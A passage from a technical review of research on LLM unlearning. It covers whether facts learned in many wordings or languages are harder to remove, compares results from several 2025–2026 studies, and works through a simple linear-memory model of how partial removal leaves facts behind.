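|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, people | Gradient ascent | Training texts | 0.59, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| Llama2-7B, people | Task vector | One new wording | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.57 |
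| Llama2-7B, people | Task vector | Three new wordings | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.55, 0.62 |
| Llama3-8B, people | Task vector | One new wording | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.56 |
| Gemma2-2B, people | Gradient ascent | One new wording | 0.57, 0.63 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Gemma2-2B, people | Task vector | Training texts | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.58 |
| Llama2-7B, authors | Gradient ascent | Training texts | 0.65, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.51 |
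| Llama2-7B, authors | Task vector | Three new wordings | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Many of the differences are small, and the tables give no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise. Still, the paraphrase-trained network did better on Norm-AUC in 18 of the 24 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five, which would be surprising if paraphrasing made no difference.

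The pattern across forget sets does not fit the argument very well. If an orderly record helps mainly when the removal request uses new words, the advantage should be larger with new wordings than with the exact training texts. By my calculation from the table, it was about half as large, averaging 0.02 on Norm-AUC with new wordings and 0.045 with the training texts.

However, the comparison is not quite fair, because when the forget set consisted of exact training texts, it contained three texts per fact for the network trained on paraphrases and only one for the other network.

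The largest reversal on training wordings came from gradient ascent on the exact training texts, where the network taught one wording had a Norm-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the network taught three. This makes sense if a narrowly stored fact is easy to remove using the exact sentence that taught it.

### A measure that favors the network that knew more

The five defeats on unseen wordings were all on Norm-AUC. On plain AUC, the paraphrase-trained network won all 24 comparisons, but it had a head start. Before unlearning, it gave the right answers in new wordings a higher average probability:

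| Model and facts | Taught one wording | Taught three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, people | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B, people | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B, people | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Llama2-7B, authors | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Plain AUC rewards this directly. Suppose that the facts to forget and the facts to keep both start with a score of s. The undivided curve is then the normalized curve shrunk by a factor of s in each direction, so the area between it and the diagonal shrinks by s². The line joining it to (1, 1) follows the diagonal and adds nothing to that area. This gives

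AUC ≈ 0.5 + s² · (Norm-AUC − 0.5)

Both Llama2-7B networks in the table had a Norm-AUC of 0.62. With their starting scores of 0.47 and 0.68, the formula gives AUCs of 0.53 and 0.56, and the published figures are 0.53 and 0.57. The two networks unlearned equally selectively, but their AUCs differed because one had a higher starting score. In the Llama3-8B example, the paraphrase-trained network unlearned less selectively but still had the higher AUC.

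The formula also explains why AUC was always 0.50 or 0.51. With starting scores of 0.12 and 0.16, even perfectly selective unlearning would produce only about 0.51. AUC is useful for measuring how much knowledge is left in absolute terms, but Norm-AUC is the better guide to whether varied storage makes facts easier to remove. The 24 wins on AUC therefore add little to the evidence that it does.

### Paraphrasing only some of the facts

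Wu and colleagues changed the study substantially for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference version by Wu and colleagues leaves out Llama3-8B, plain AUC and the forget sets made of exact training texts. It adds another model, Qwen3-4B, and another method, gradient difference. The counts of 44 and 39 are gone. So are all five reversals on unseen wordings, since three of them came from Llama3-8B and two from exact training texts. (The two versions also differ on whether the 40 author facts to forget were everything about two authors or a random selection, although the scores they share are the same.)

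With gradient ascent and task vectors, the paraphrase-trained network now had the higher Norm-AUC in 18 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other two. With gradient difference, which also trains on the facts to be kept, its advantage was about 0.05 on the authors but almost zero on the people (0.639 against 0.636 with one new wording, and 0.646 against 0.645 with three).

The most informative addition is a pair of training conditions. In one, Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the facts they would later try to remove, and in the other, only the facts to be kept. The table gives Norm-AUC averaged over the two main methods and two kinds of forget set.

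| Model and facts | Nothing paraphrased | Only facts to forget | Only facts to keep | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, people | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, people | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, people | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, authors | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, authors | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing only the facts to forget made unlearning less selective in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Paraphrasing only the facts to keep made it more selective in 19 and left it unchanged in one. When the facts to keep were already paraphrased, paraphrasing the facts to forget as well made little difference or slightly reduced selectivity. So the benefit of paraphrasing everything seems to come from paraphrasing the facts to keep, which are then damaged less when the method tries to remove the others.

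Paraphrasing a whole training set may well make later unlearning more selective, and Wu and colleagues still recommend it. But in these experiments, training the network on several wordings of a particular fact did not make that fact easier to remove. The June abstract presented better unlearning after paraphrasing as a key finding, but the conference abstract by Wu and colleagues does not mention it.

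A defender of the orderly-record argument could reply with the celebrity effect, in which paraphrasing some people's biographies led Allen-Zhu and Li's network to store other people's facts in a more orderly way too. Paraphrasing only the facts to keep might therefore have improved the storage of the facts to forget and made them easier to target. But Wu and colleagues did not probe how their networks stored the facts, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

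### Unequal exposure

Repetition is a simpler explanation for much of this. In both versions of the study, facts with three descriptions also appeared three times as often as facts with one, because the number of passes over the training data was the same. With Gemma2-2B, for example, they appeared 24 times rather than 8.

The networks therefore differed in repetition as well as storage diversity, unlike those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Facts seen three times as often may withstand damage better, whether they are meant to be removed or kept. That would explain why unlearning was harder when only the target facts had paraphrases and easier when only the other facts did. A fair test of variety would compare one description shown 15 times with three descriptions shown 5 times each.

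### How far the results reach

Three paraphrases may be too few to test a claim about varied storage. In *Physics of Language Models*, accuracy kept rising as Allen-Zhu and Li added more wordings and orders. But *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which describes a way to teach models new facts from a little text, reports that accuracy began to level off at around three paraphrases. That result concerns learning, and the number needed to affect unlearning could be different. The paraphrases were also much more alike than a biography and a court record, or an English sentence and a Russian one.

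All the networks were existing models that learned the invented facts in a short period of further training. Wu and colleagues think their findings may extend to facts learned in a model's original training, but they did not test this. They also did not try newer methods, such as NPO, that limit the damage gradient ascent does.

That damage was severe in every condition. The conference version also reports a network's score on the other facts once its score on the target facts had fallen to 0.1. For Llama2-7B and the facts about people, gradient ascent with one new wording left a score of 0.16 in the network taught one wording and 0.15 in the network taught three, so both had lost most of what they were supposed to keep. Task vectors with three new wordings left higher scores, 0.22 and 0.25.

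Finally, these experiments measured how readily the networks still gave the facts, but did not test whether further training would bring them back. A lower probability in an unseen wording is better evidence of removal than a wrong answer to a familiar question, but the fact may still only be suppressed. Variety could even make a fact easier to suppress but harder to remove. If a network ties a fact firmly to a person's name, unlearning might weaken the fact in every wording at once, and a little retraining on one wording might restore it in all of them.

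## The view that the removal request matters more than the storage

The first two views explain the difficulty of removal by how the network learned the fact, while a third explains it by the removal request. On this view, removal works well when the forget set covers most of a fact's routes and the fact has little to do with the knowledge that must stay. Results from Xiang and colleagues point toward this view. Their network taught in three languages still answered in Russian after unlearning in English, but it lost nearly everything when the forget set was in all three languages.

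The earlier formula for surviving routes needs only a small change to express this. Suppose the forget set covers k of a fact's m routes. Each covered route survives with probability s₁ and each of the others with a higher probability s₂, all independently. The probability that at least one route survives is then

1 − (1 − s₁)^k · (1 − s₂)^(m − k)

Suppose a route has a 2% chance of surviving if the forget set covers it (s₁ = 0.02) and a 20% chance if it doesn't (s₂ = 0.2). A fact with ten routes then survives 87% of the time if the forget set covers one of them, 70% if it covers five and 18% if it covers all ten. A single-route fact survives 20% of the time if the forget set misses its route, so a complete request can remove a widely stored fact about as reliably as a request that misses the route removes a narrowly stored one. Storage still matters in this formula, because a single-route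 fact has only a 2% chance of surviving a complete request.

### Unlearning in one language and testing in 173 others

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured coverage on a much larger scale than earlier work. Starting mainly from TOFU, they prepared questions in 174 combinations of language and script, and in 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged. They taught the facts to small models from the Aya, Qwen and Llama families in 27 languages, with one language per network, which gave 81 networks. They then applied three unlearning methods to each network, in the language it had learned the facts in. Another 44, made from networks taught in three languages, brought the total to 287 unlearned networks.

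Teaching a network facts in one language gave it some access to them in others. The probability of the correct answer rose by 0.82 on average in the language it was taught in, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

The next table shows how much of this knowledge the unlearning removed, where 100% means the level of a retain-only model. In the third column, both the questions and the answers are in another language.

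| Method | Removed in the language of learning | Removed in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Gradient difference reached the most languages, but its average of 110.5% means it often overshot, pushing the correct answer below the retain-only level. Under RMU, the most knowledge remained in Russian in 27 of the 70 networks that Skow and colleagues compared. All of these networks had learned the facts in one language, so a forget set in that language can miss routes to them even when storage is narrow.

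Unlearning a fact through questions in one alphabet can leave it almost intact when the same question is written in another. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One question was which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Over 16 runs, the loss on the answer rose more when the forget set and the test used the same alphabet than when they used different ones, by 6.05 with SimNPO and by 8.26 with RMU. A difference of 6 corresponds to a probability about 400 times lower.

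English paraphrases differed less. After unlearning, a network gave the right answer a probability of 0.83 when the question began with "Tell me the full name", and 0.62 when a slightly reordered version began with "What is the full name". In all three model families, the answer stayed most accessible when the question had a changed modal verb (such as "can" or "might"). But those questions had also worked best before unlearning, so their lead may have little to do with unlearning itself.

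### From questions to blanks and multiple choice

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* that format matters too. They used facts about 200 real celebrities, such as Stephen King, and tested each fact as a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, or a question whose answer the network had to spell out letter by letter. The forget sets were questions for refusal training and direct preference optimization, and ordinary prose for the other two methods. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama3-8B.

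| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Direct preference optimization | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

The two methods that used questions worked best on questions, and the two that used prose worked best on fill-in-the-blank items. None did well on multiple choice, where the network only has to produce a letter such as "A", and training on the forget set never made that letter less likely. Part of the gap comes from the test, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Even perfect unlearning would have lowered the score only from 71% to about 25%, a relative drop of about 65%. The actual drops were far smaller.

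A large drop in score can also be misleading. In a second model, Mistral-7B, NPO cut the score on spelled-out answers by 80%, but the score on facts about people the model was supposed to remember fell by 72%. The model had mostly lost its ability to spell out answers.

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) extended the question to facts that the forget set only implies. If a network forgets that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, it should no longer be able to name William's father or give the birthday of Charles's son. They report that most of the 13 methods they tested, counting variants with different retain terms, left such related facts largely intact. In the middle layers of networks unlearned with gradient ascent, the correct answer still rose towards the top of the ranking of possible next words.

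Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods erase only the exact expressions in the forget set. Their TOFU results are weak evidence for this, because the methods barely erased even those expressions. After gradient ascent on 5% of the data, Llama2-7B still gave the original answers a probability of 83% on the original questions and 60% on reworded ones, compared with 15% and 12% for a retain-only model. The researchers had chosen the strength of each method to keep the networks useful, which in this case seems to have left most of the knowledge in place, however the question was worded.

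Leaving related facts out of the removal request can also weaken forgetting, when the network can infer the target from them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares two forget sets of 236 examples each, only one of which included such supporting facts. Including them improved forgetting with all five methods, by 0.033 to 0.167 on a scale up to 1. Since the sets were the same size, the gain came from what they covered.

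### Paraphrasing the forget set

If narrow coverage is the problem, writing the forget set in more varied language should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* while studying why forgotten facts sometimes return after a network trains on harmless text that doesn't contain them.

The researchers took a Llama-2-7b model trained on the TOFU dataset and made it forget ten authors. They tracked whether it could give an author's full name from a question stating the author's place and date of birth, such as Kuwait City in 1956. They then trained the model further on one of two sets of questions. The first asked for other details about the same ten authors, and the second used similar wording to ask for the full names of different authors. Neither set revealed the missing names, since a retain-only model trained on them never produced those names.

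Similar wording mattered far more than a shared topic in bringing back forgotten names. After 23 training steps on full-name questions about other people, the network again produced 80% of the forgotten names. Training on questions about the forgotten authors brought back none.

Yoon and colleagues traced this to the fixed phrasing of the answers, most of which open with something like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had suppressed those opening words more than the names. When the researchers supplied the opening, the network completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names made the opening likely again, and the network then produced the forgotten names too.

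They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in the forget set in many ways, discarding versions that changed the meaning or were too alike. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the new forget set, training on the full-name questions no longer brought back any names. Supplying the opening words brought back 30% of the names after 25 steps, and none after that.

The test involved only ten authors, and the questions used to recover the names resembled the old forget set much more than the varied one. An attacker who trained the network on questions resembling the paraphrases in the varied set might recover more names. Still, the results with the opening words supplied suggest that the varied set had weakened the network's knowledge of the names themselves.

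### Choosing which languages to cover

Nobody can write a forget set in every wording and language, so Skow and colleagues asked which few languages would best cover the rest. They taught networks the facts in six languages and unlearned them with SimNPO in one, two or three. Each language added to the forget set also weakened the facts in the languages still left out. Averaged over nine networks and every choice of languages, the networks kept 82% of their knowledge in the left-out languages after unlearning in one language, 59% after two and 36% after three.

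The choice of languages for the removal request also made a large difference. After Tiny Aya was taught in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, removal in the best set of three languages left 29% of the knowledge in the other three, while removal in the worst set left 59%.

Their method for choosing, COVER, does not need to see the facts to be removed in any language outside the forget set. It gives the network unrelated questions in each language and records the activations. For a source language s and a target language t, it measures how similar the activations for a question in s are to those for its translation in t. It then subtracts the similarity to the closest question in t that means something else. The average result, M(s→t), is high when the network represents a question and its translation as distinctly the same thing. A simple version of the method scores a set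 of languages S by

coverage(S) = average over each t outside S of the largest M(s→t) for any s in S

and picks the set with the highest score. The full version combines six measures of this kind, such as the coverage of the worst-served language, with weights learned from earlier unlearning runs.

In six tests on new removal requests, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less knowledge in the uncovered languages than an average choice of three languages did, but 27% to 45% of the knowledge in those languages remained. In one test with a Llama model, COVER gained 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.9, while reusing the best languages from an earlier request gained 11.3 points. On real, human-translated news articles, the improvement was 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen.

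Choosing the three languages that worked best on their own was less effective than using COVER. With that choice, Llama still fully disclosed 32% of the forgotten answers, compared with 26% for COVER and 29% for a few sets picked at random. Languages that each work well alone may all cover the same routes.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) adds that forgetting can spread better from one language to another than in reverse, so a list of similar languages isn't enough to plan a forget set.

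### What broad coverage costs

Skow and colleagues argue against unlearning in every language because it does more damage. Their figures, averaged over the nine networks taught in six languages, support this only in part:

| Languages in the forget set | Forgotten answers fully disclosed | Gibberish | Loss on facts to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
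| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

Gibberish answers were more than five times as common with all six languages as with English alone, but these were answers to questions about the forgotten facts. The probability of correct answers about facts to be kept fell by almost the same amount in both cases (last column). The best three languages did less damage, but the researchers had picked them after seeing the results, partly because they did little damage.

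Other evidence suggests that the harm to other knowledge depends on what the extra texts contain. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, paraphrasing the forget set reduced the harm because forgetting took fewer steps. A combined score for facts about other invented authors was 0.31 with the paraphrased forget set and 0.16 with the original one. Both networks still did poorly, however, giving correct answers about those authors average probabilities of only 0.06 and 0.004. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which concerns removing everything about a person or other entity, reports that lower coverage weakened forgetting while knowledge of neighboring subjects stayed fairly stable.

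In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, by contrast, adding supporting facts reduced nearby knowledge with every method. For gradient ascent, its score fell from 0.857 to 0.745. Paraphrases give more ways to reach the same fact, but supporting facts are separate facts that someone may want the network to keep. Broad forgetting can also just be damage. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that when forgetting spread strongly across languages, the network had often lost knowledge it was meant to keep.

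### Facts that share a biography

Wu and colleagues tested the other half of the third view, entanglement, in a second experiment in the June 2025 version of their study. This time they trained networks on three versions of each invented person's biography, each combining all of that person's facts in a short narrative. They then tried to remove the same 100 facts as before, which were scattered at random among the 100 people.

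The methods scored between 0.45 and 0.61 on Norm-AUC, where 0.5 means that a method damages the target facts and the other facts equally. Most scores were close to 0.5, so the methods could hardly remove one fact from a biography without removing the rest.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the entanglement. In one, they changed the request and removed all 102 facts about 12 people, so that each biography contained mostly facts to forget or mostly facts to keep. Norm-AUC rose by between 0.02 and 0.13. In the other, they kept the scattered request but trained the networks on biographies that gave each fact its own sentence. Norm-AUC rose by between 0.09 and 0.14. The averages below cover three models, two methods and forget sets of one or three new wordings.

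| Training texts | Facts to forget | Average Norm-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for each fact | Scattered | 0.63 |
| Three sentences for each fact | Scattered | 0.64 |
| Three woven biographies for each person | Scattered | 0.50 |
| Three woven biographies for each person | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences | Scattered | 0.61 |

Going from one sentence to three changed the average by 0.01, while replacing the three sentences with three woven biographies, which kept the number of descriptions the same, changed it by 0.14. In these experiments, the text's other content mattered far more than the number of versions.

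Entanglement may not explain all of that difference. The forget sets in the table were single sentences, which look much more like the separate-sentence training texts than like a narrative, so poor coverage may explain some of the failure with woven biographies. Consistent with this, using the original biographies as the forget set raised the average for the scattered facts from 0.50 to 0.55, although those biographies also contained facts to be kept. For whole people, where coverage and separation were both good, the average was 0.62.

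Entanglement with other facts may help a fact survive one unlearning method but make it more vulnerable to another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly the facts mentioned in a question were connected and compared this with how much a network still revealed after unlearning. The two were correlated, but the correlation was positive for one unlearning method and negative for another.

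### Does coverage matter only because storage is varied?

Someone who holds the first view could accept nearly all of this and say it restates their own position. If a fact had only one route, any forget set that reached that route would cover everything. Coverage becomes a problem because the network learned facts in many contexts, which gave them many routes.

The celebrity facts in Ye and colleagues' study fit this reply, since the models had presumably learned them from many texts. But the coverage of the removal request also mattered when facts were stored narrowly. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, which typically gives each fact in one question-and-answer pair, and paraphrasing the forget set still made a large difference. The 81 networks that Skow and colleagues taught facts in one language could answer in others because they had already learned to connect the languages.

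The first experiment by Wu and colleagues varied storage and coverage separately, so it allows a more direct check. Using three new wordings in the forget set instead of one raised Norm-AUC by about 0.03 on average, both in networks taught one wording and in those taught three. If coverage mattered only because of varied storage, the gain should have been larger in the networks taught three. The effect is small, though, and using three wordings also gave the unlearning method three times as much text.

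The comparison between languages supports the reply better. Networks taught in one language kept about 18% of their knowledge in other languages after SimNPO was used to unlearn it in the original language. Networks taught in six languages kept between 72% and 88% after unlearning in one of them, depending on the model and the set of languages. Training on a fact directly in a language seems to make it much harder to remove by unlearning in another language, as Xiang and colleagues also found.

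However, this was not a controlled comparison. The first figure covers many languages in which the networks had never seen the facts and often knew them poorly, while the second covers only five languages, all of which the networks had trained on directly. The networks behind the second figure also saw each fact in six languages during each pass over the data. Comparing networks taught in one language with networks taught in three would have been closer to a fair test, but Skow and colleagues report no results for their 44 unlearned three-language networks.

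The two views imply different results for a complete request, one whose forget set covers every language the network learned the fact in. If varied storage itself makes a fact harder to remove, some difference should remain even after a complete request. Little difference remained in the Qwen experiments by Xiang and colleagues, where the network taught only in English and the one taught in three languages both scored about 3 or less. Those scores measure what the networks still answered, and the knowledge may have been easier to restore in one than in the other.

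A complete request is also much easier to make in an experiment than for a real model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) attributes many unlearning failures to forget sets that leave out things the model has memorized or include things it hasn't. The proposed remedy, CONFS, builds a forget set to match the model's knowledge without access to the training data, and it came close to an ideal forget set on several measures. So far, CONFS has dealt only with simple subject-relation-object facts about particular people and things. For other kinds of knowledge, whoever writes the request has more to find and more chances to miss something when a fact was learned in more contexts.

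## Does a network store a fact once or many times?

The first two views differ on what training in several contexts does to a network. On one view, each context adds its own trace of the fact, so an unlearning method has to remove every trace. On the other, every context strengthens the same record, so one well-targeted change can remove the fact whatever question is asked. The earlier calculation of surviving routes showed how much it matters which view is right.

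A distributed representation has no separate copies of a fact that we could count like copies of a file on a disk, so "once" and "many times" need another meaning.

### Directions instead of copies

A question about Reid Perry's father produces a pattern of activations in each layer of the network. The pattern is a list of numbers, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the patterns are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. We call the pattern that a storage context produces its key, because the layer's weights use it to look up the answer.

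An English sentence, a French sentence and Richard Perry's biography produce three keys. If all three point in the same direction, the weights connect that one direction to the answer, and the network has stored the fact once, no matter how many inputs produce it. If the keys are at right angles to each other, connecting one to the answer does not connect the others. The network then has three separate traces of the fact, even though all three may be spread over the same weights.

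Between these extremes, each key has a part in common with the others and a remainder of its own:

k_i = √ρ · s + √(1 − ρ) · e_i

Here s is the shared direction, e_i is the direction specific to context i, and all the directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The cosine between any two keys is then ρ. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, each key goes from entirely context-specific to entirely shared.

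The answer can differ from layer to layer. If Xiang and colleagues are right that unlearning mostly affects the late layers, a network could hold a fact once in its middle layers and still have a separate way of expressing it in each language.

### A small linear memory

A very simple memory illustrates what follows from partial sharing. Its numbers come from algebra, not from an experiment.

The memory is a list of weights w, and its response to a key k is w·k, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A response of 1 means full recall of the answer and 0 means none. The memory stores a fact in m contexts if its response is 1 for all m keys. Many lists of weights meet this condition. The memory uses the smallest, which is also the one gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

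All the keys play the same role, so w must be a multiple of their sum. That sum gives each stored key a response of 1 from itself and ρ from each of the other m − 1 keys. Dividing by the total gives

w = (k_1 + … + k_m) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Now suppose a forget set covers r of the stored keys, and removal makes the smallest change that brings the responses to those keys down to 0. By the same reasoning, this change subtracts the sum of the requested keys divided by 1 + (r − 1)ρ. A stored key that the forget set leaves out has a cosine of ρ with each of them, so its response falls by rρ / (1 + (r − 1)ρ). What remains is

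1 − rρ / (1 + (r − 1)ρ) = (1 − ρ) / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

How much remains at a missed context depends only on how many contexts the request covered and how similar the keys are. It does not depend on m, the number of stored contexts.

The forget set may also use a wording that was absent from training. Suppose its key has a cosine of ρ with every stored key. Before removal, the memory's response to it is mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), and removal brings that to 0. Each stored key loses ρ times as much, which leaves

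1 − mρ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table gives the results when ρ is 0.5.

| Contexts stored | Forget set | Most that remains at any stored key |
|---|---|---|
| One | That context | 0 |
| One | One unseen wording | 0.75 |
| Three | One of the three | 0.50 |
| Three | Two of the three | 0.33 |
| Three | All three | 0 |
| Three | One unseen wording | 0.625 |

This table has results that fit both opposing views. When the request repeats one training sentence, a fact stored in one context disappears, while a fact stored in three keeps half its strength in the other two, which suggests that variety makes removal harder. When the request uses a new wording, the fact with three contexts loses more, which suggests the opposite. A request that covers every stored context leaves nothing in either case, as the third view would predict.

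The advantage with new wordings comes from the shared direction. Weight in that direction contributes to the response in every context, so the solution with the smallest weights stores more of the fact there as contexts are added. The shared part supplies half of the response with one stored context, three-quarters with three and 91% with ten. An unseen wording has only the shared direction in common with the stored keys, so it affects a fact more when the fact relies more on that direction.

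The advantage is limited, though. However many contexts the memory has stored, removing the fact with one unseen wording leaves at least half of the response at each of them. If someone then asks in another new wording, the response is 0.25 for the fact stored once, down from 0.5, and 0.375 for the fact stored three times, down from 0.75. Both responses have halved, but the varied fact is still easier to retrieve because it started higher.

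### Where real networks depart from it

The memory is linear, so halving the strength of a record halves the response. A language model, however, turns its internal signals into probabilities, so a half-strength signal might be enough for a confident answer or too weak to produce any answer.

In the linear memory, each context added to the forget set removes less from the missed contexts than the one before it. With ρ at 0.5, the first removes 0.5 and the second only 0.17. Networks have tended to do the opposite. In the three-language experiment by Xiang and colleagues, unlearning in Chinese and Russian together caused about twice as much loss in English as the sum of the losses from unlearning in each alone. In the tests by Skow and colleagues, the knowledge left in uncovered languages fell from 82% to 59% to 36% as the forget set grew from one language to three. With ρ chosen to match the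 82%, the linear memory predicts 69% and 60% for the other two.

A threshold would explain the difference. The network would keep answering correctly as its shared record weakened, and fail only once the record fell below the threshold. In that case, the record may be considerably damaged even if the network still scores well in Russian after unlearning in English, and may be only just below the threshold when the network fails to answer.

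The memory also contains no facts to keep. In a real network, subtracting the key of a fact to forget disturbs every other fact whose key is not at right angles to it. The model therefore can't show how selective unlearning is, which is what Wu and colleagues measured, or explain why their unlearning became less selective when they paraphrased only the facts to forget.

Removal in the memory stops when the response reaches 0, but gradient ascent continues past 0. If it drives the response at one of three stored keys down to −1, with ρ at 0.5, the response at the other two falls to 0. Going past 0 can therefore remove a fact from contexts that stopping at 0 would miss, but it also does twice as much damage to nearby retained facts. This may be why gradient difference, which often pushed answers below the retain-only level in the tests by Skow and colleagues, also reached the most languages.

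Finally, ρ is set in advance in the memory, whereas a network learns its own keys. Varied training might bring the keys for one fact closer together, which would make each easier to reach from the others. Experiments are needed to measure how much the keys overlap in practice.

### Early attempts to locate facts

Before 2025, researchers more often asked where a network stores a fact than how many times. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues scrambled the name of the subject in a prompt so that the network stopped giving the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name often brought the answer back. Their editing method, ROME, changed one such layer and could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

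Two later findings weakened the idea that the fact was stored only there. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layer where such tracing located a fact poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. Jacques Thibodeau found in 2022 that editing a model's information about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage", the French word for it.

Backup components were another complication. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research traced how GPT-2 small works out which name should end a sentence. When they disabled the parts that normally supplied the name, other parts that had contributed little took over much of the job. Tom McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation between whole layers in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. This redundancy differs from having a separate trace for each context, because the backup responds to the same prompt. Even a fact learned from one sentence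 could have this kind of backup.

### A shared part across languages

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to separate the part of a set of facts shared across languages from the parts specific to each language, and to remove each separately. They translated TOFU from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. The models had to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors.

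Their main method, UNLEARN, works on directions in the weights. It takes the network one layer at a time, freezes the rest, and trains a small matrix on the facts to be forgotten. The matrix is limited to a few directions, which together form a subspace that the facts can use. Next, the method subtracts whatever overlaps with related knowledge. For a direction a that overlaps with a related direction b, it keeps

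a − (a·b / b·b) · b

which is at right angles to b. Finally, it subtracts the resulting matrix from the network's weights, or a blend of that matrix and the original one.

Lizzo and Heck compared the subspaces for the different languages to look for a shared part. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all the languages, and the networks stayed useful. Removing the rest of one language's subspace caused forgetting mainly in that language, with a modest loss of utility. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the method more fully and reports the same intervention again, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

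That evidence favors the view that the languages share part of a stored fact and that each also has a part of its own. Removing the shared part affected all the languages, which could not have happened if their traces were fully separate. If they had only a single record, there would have been no separate part whose removal affected just one language.

It also differs from the linear memory, where the two parts add up, so a fact stored in three contexts with ρ at 0.5 keeps three-quarters of its strength in a context that loses only its remainder. In the networks, losing the remainder for one language was enough to cause forgetting in that language. Perhaps each answer needs both parts, with the shared part holding the fact and the remainder helping to express it. Removing a remainder would then suppress the fact in one language, since the fact would still be there for every other language.

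Ordinary use of UNLEARN gave more mixed results. The table shows forget quality for Llama 3. Lizzo and Heck counted any value above 0.1 as successful, and every value was far below 0.001 before unlearning.

| Unlearned in | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
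| Hindi | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

Forgetting spread freely among the three European languages. It spread from English to Hindi only when the Hindi was written in Latin letters, which suggests that part of the remainder comes from the script rather than the language. Forgetting also spread better from English to other languages than from them to English. A cosine is the same in both directions, so a single value of ρ could not produce this difference. Lizzo and Heck think this is probably because English made up more of the models' original training data.

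Unlearning in all languages but one improved forgetting in the remaining language, no matter which one was left out. This agrees with the formula for the linear memory, in which less remains at a missed context as r grows.

A high forget quality does not prove that the facts were removed, and the networks did not always stay useful. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's utility in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28. UNLEARN finds its subspaces by training new matrices on the facts, so these subspaces show where the facts could be stored, not necessarily where the network had stored them. The researchers did not test whether further training could recover the facts, leaving that for future work.

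The experiments varied the language of the forget set but not the number of languages in which a network had learned each fact, which is their main gap here. They support the existence of a shared part, but we can't tell from them whether it grows with variety, as it does in the linear memory.

### What else changes when a network forgets Paris

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) shows much narrower sharing. Sondej and Yang took a Llama model with about one billion weights and computed the weight change that would make it forget "The capital of France is Paris". They then computed the corresponding changes for other sentences and measured the cosine between each of these changes and the first.

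| Sentence | Similarity of the weight change |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid (in English) | 84% |
| The capital of France is Paris, in German | 54% |
| The same in Spanish | 48% |
| The same in Russian | 16% |
| The same in Portuguese | 4% |

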